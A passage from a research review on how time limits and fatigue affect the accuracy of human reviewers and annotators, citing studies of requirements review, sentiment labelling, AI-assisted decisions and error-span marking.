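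The comparison isn't entirely fair because the groups took part in different years, and the students without a limit worked unsupervised and reported their own hours. Part of their grade also depended on how well they wrote their reports, so they may have spent some of the extra time writing. Mäntylä and Itkonen also describe a study of people reviewing requirements documents without a deadline, in which dividing the hours among more people made little difference. One person found 18% of the defects in four hours, while two people found 16% in two hours each. One person found 21% in six hours, while three found 22.5% in two hours each.

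In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues used a better-controlled design. Students reviewed one requirements document under time pressure and another without it, and half of them did the pressured review first. The researchers created the pressure by multiplying a student's points by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, by 1 for finishing in 45, and by 0.2 for taking 85. The 54 students produced 97 reviews. Under pressure, they found more defects per minute and did not find significantly fewer in total.

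The reviewers may still have missed a few more errors. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of the research, reports that pressure reduced the number of defects found, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.342). A reward for speed also puts less pressure on reviewers than a deadline does, because they can give up some points to spend longer on a difficult passage.

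People in other tasks have also lost little accuracy when they hurried. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people without AI help were right 58% of the time with no timer and 59% with one, and the timer made them about a third faster. Showing AI advice at the start sped people up further but made them rely on it too much. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), raising the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds improved accuracy only very slightly, and the researchers then tried 120 seconds. The longer limits helped most when people had only the passage, without arguments about the answer.

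These results suggest that people can often work faster without missing many more errors, but there must be a limit. A rater with three minutes for a passage of about 3,800 words, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, probably has too little time. More time doesn't guarantee success, since OpenAI's contractors missed many planted bugs even with about 50 minutes per review.

None of these experiments varied both the reporting format and the time limit. A strict limit could make marking less effective, because choosing where each highlight starts and ends takes time away from reading. The extra 36 seconds in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues would use up a fifth of a three-minute limit.

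### Tired raters

A time limit affects every answer, including the first of the day. Fatigue builds up over a session and can affect even raters with no time limit, so a longer limit won't necessarily fix fatigue.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three. Agreement among the raters fell most steeply in the same batches. The longer runs could mean that the raters had begun repeating labels without thinking, or that the later texts happened to be more alike.

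*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) tracked the misses and false alarms of people assigning topic codes to Reddit posts. Both rose modestly over the last fifth of the documents. A lower threshold for assigning codes would have raised false alarms but reduced misses, so the coders seem to have become less accurate, unless the last documents were harder. The paper suggests fatigue or a gradual change in how the coders applied the codes as possible causes.

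*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no sign of fatigue among people who compared pairs of documents to look for AI-assisted writing. The share choosing one kind of document as human-written was about 46% in the early, middle and late parts of a session. But this was close to an even split, so accuracy had little room to fall. The fastest quarter of responses, those under 10.6 seconds, were near chance.

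In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, raters using Error Span Annotation became about 0.17 seconds faster with each segment. This could reflect practice or declining care, so speed alone can't show whether a rater is tired. The number of errors raters catch is a better guide. In the AI-assisted version, raters deleted, kept and added marks at about the same rate throughout the task, so they don't seem to have started accepting every suggested mark.

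Detailed forms might tire people sooner because they involve more decisions. The six physicians in the medical study rated the sentence format as more mentally demanding than whole-answer rating (4.5 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale) and said it took more effort (4.8 versus 4.0). But they found it less frustrating (1.5 versus 2.5) and felt slightly less rushed, even though each answer took them almost twice as long.
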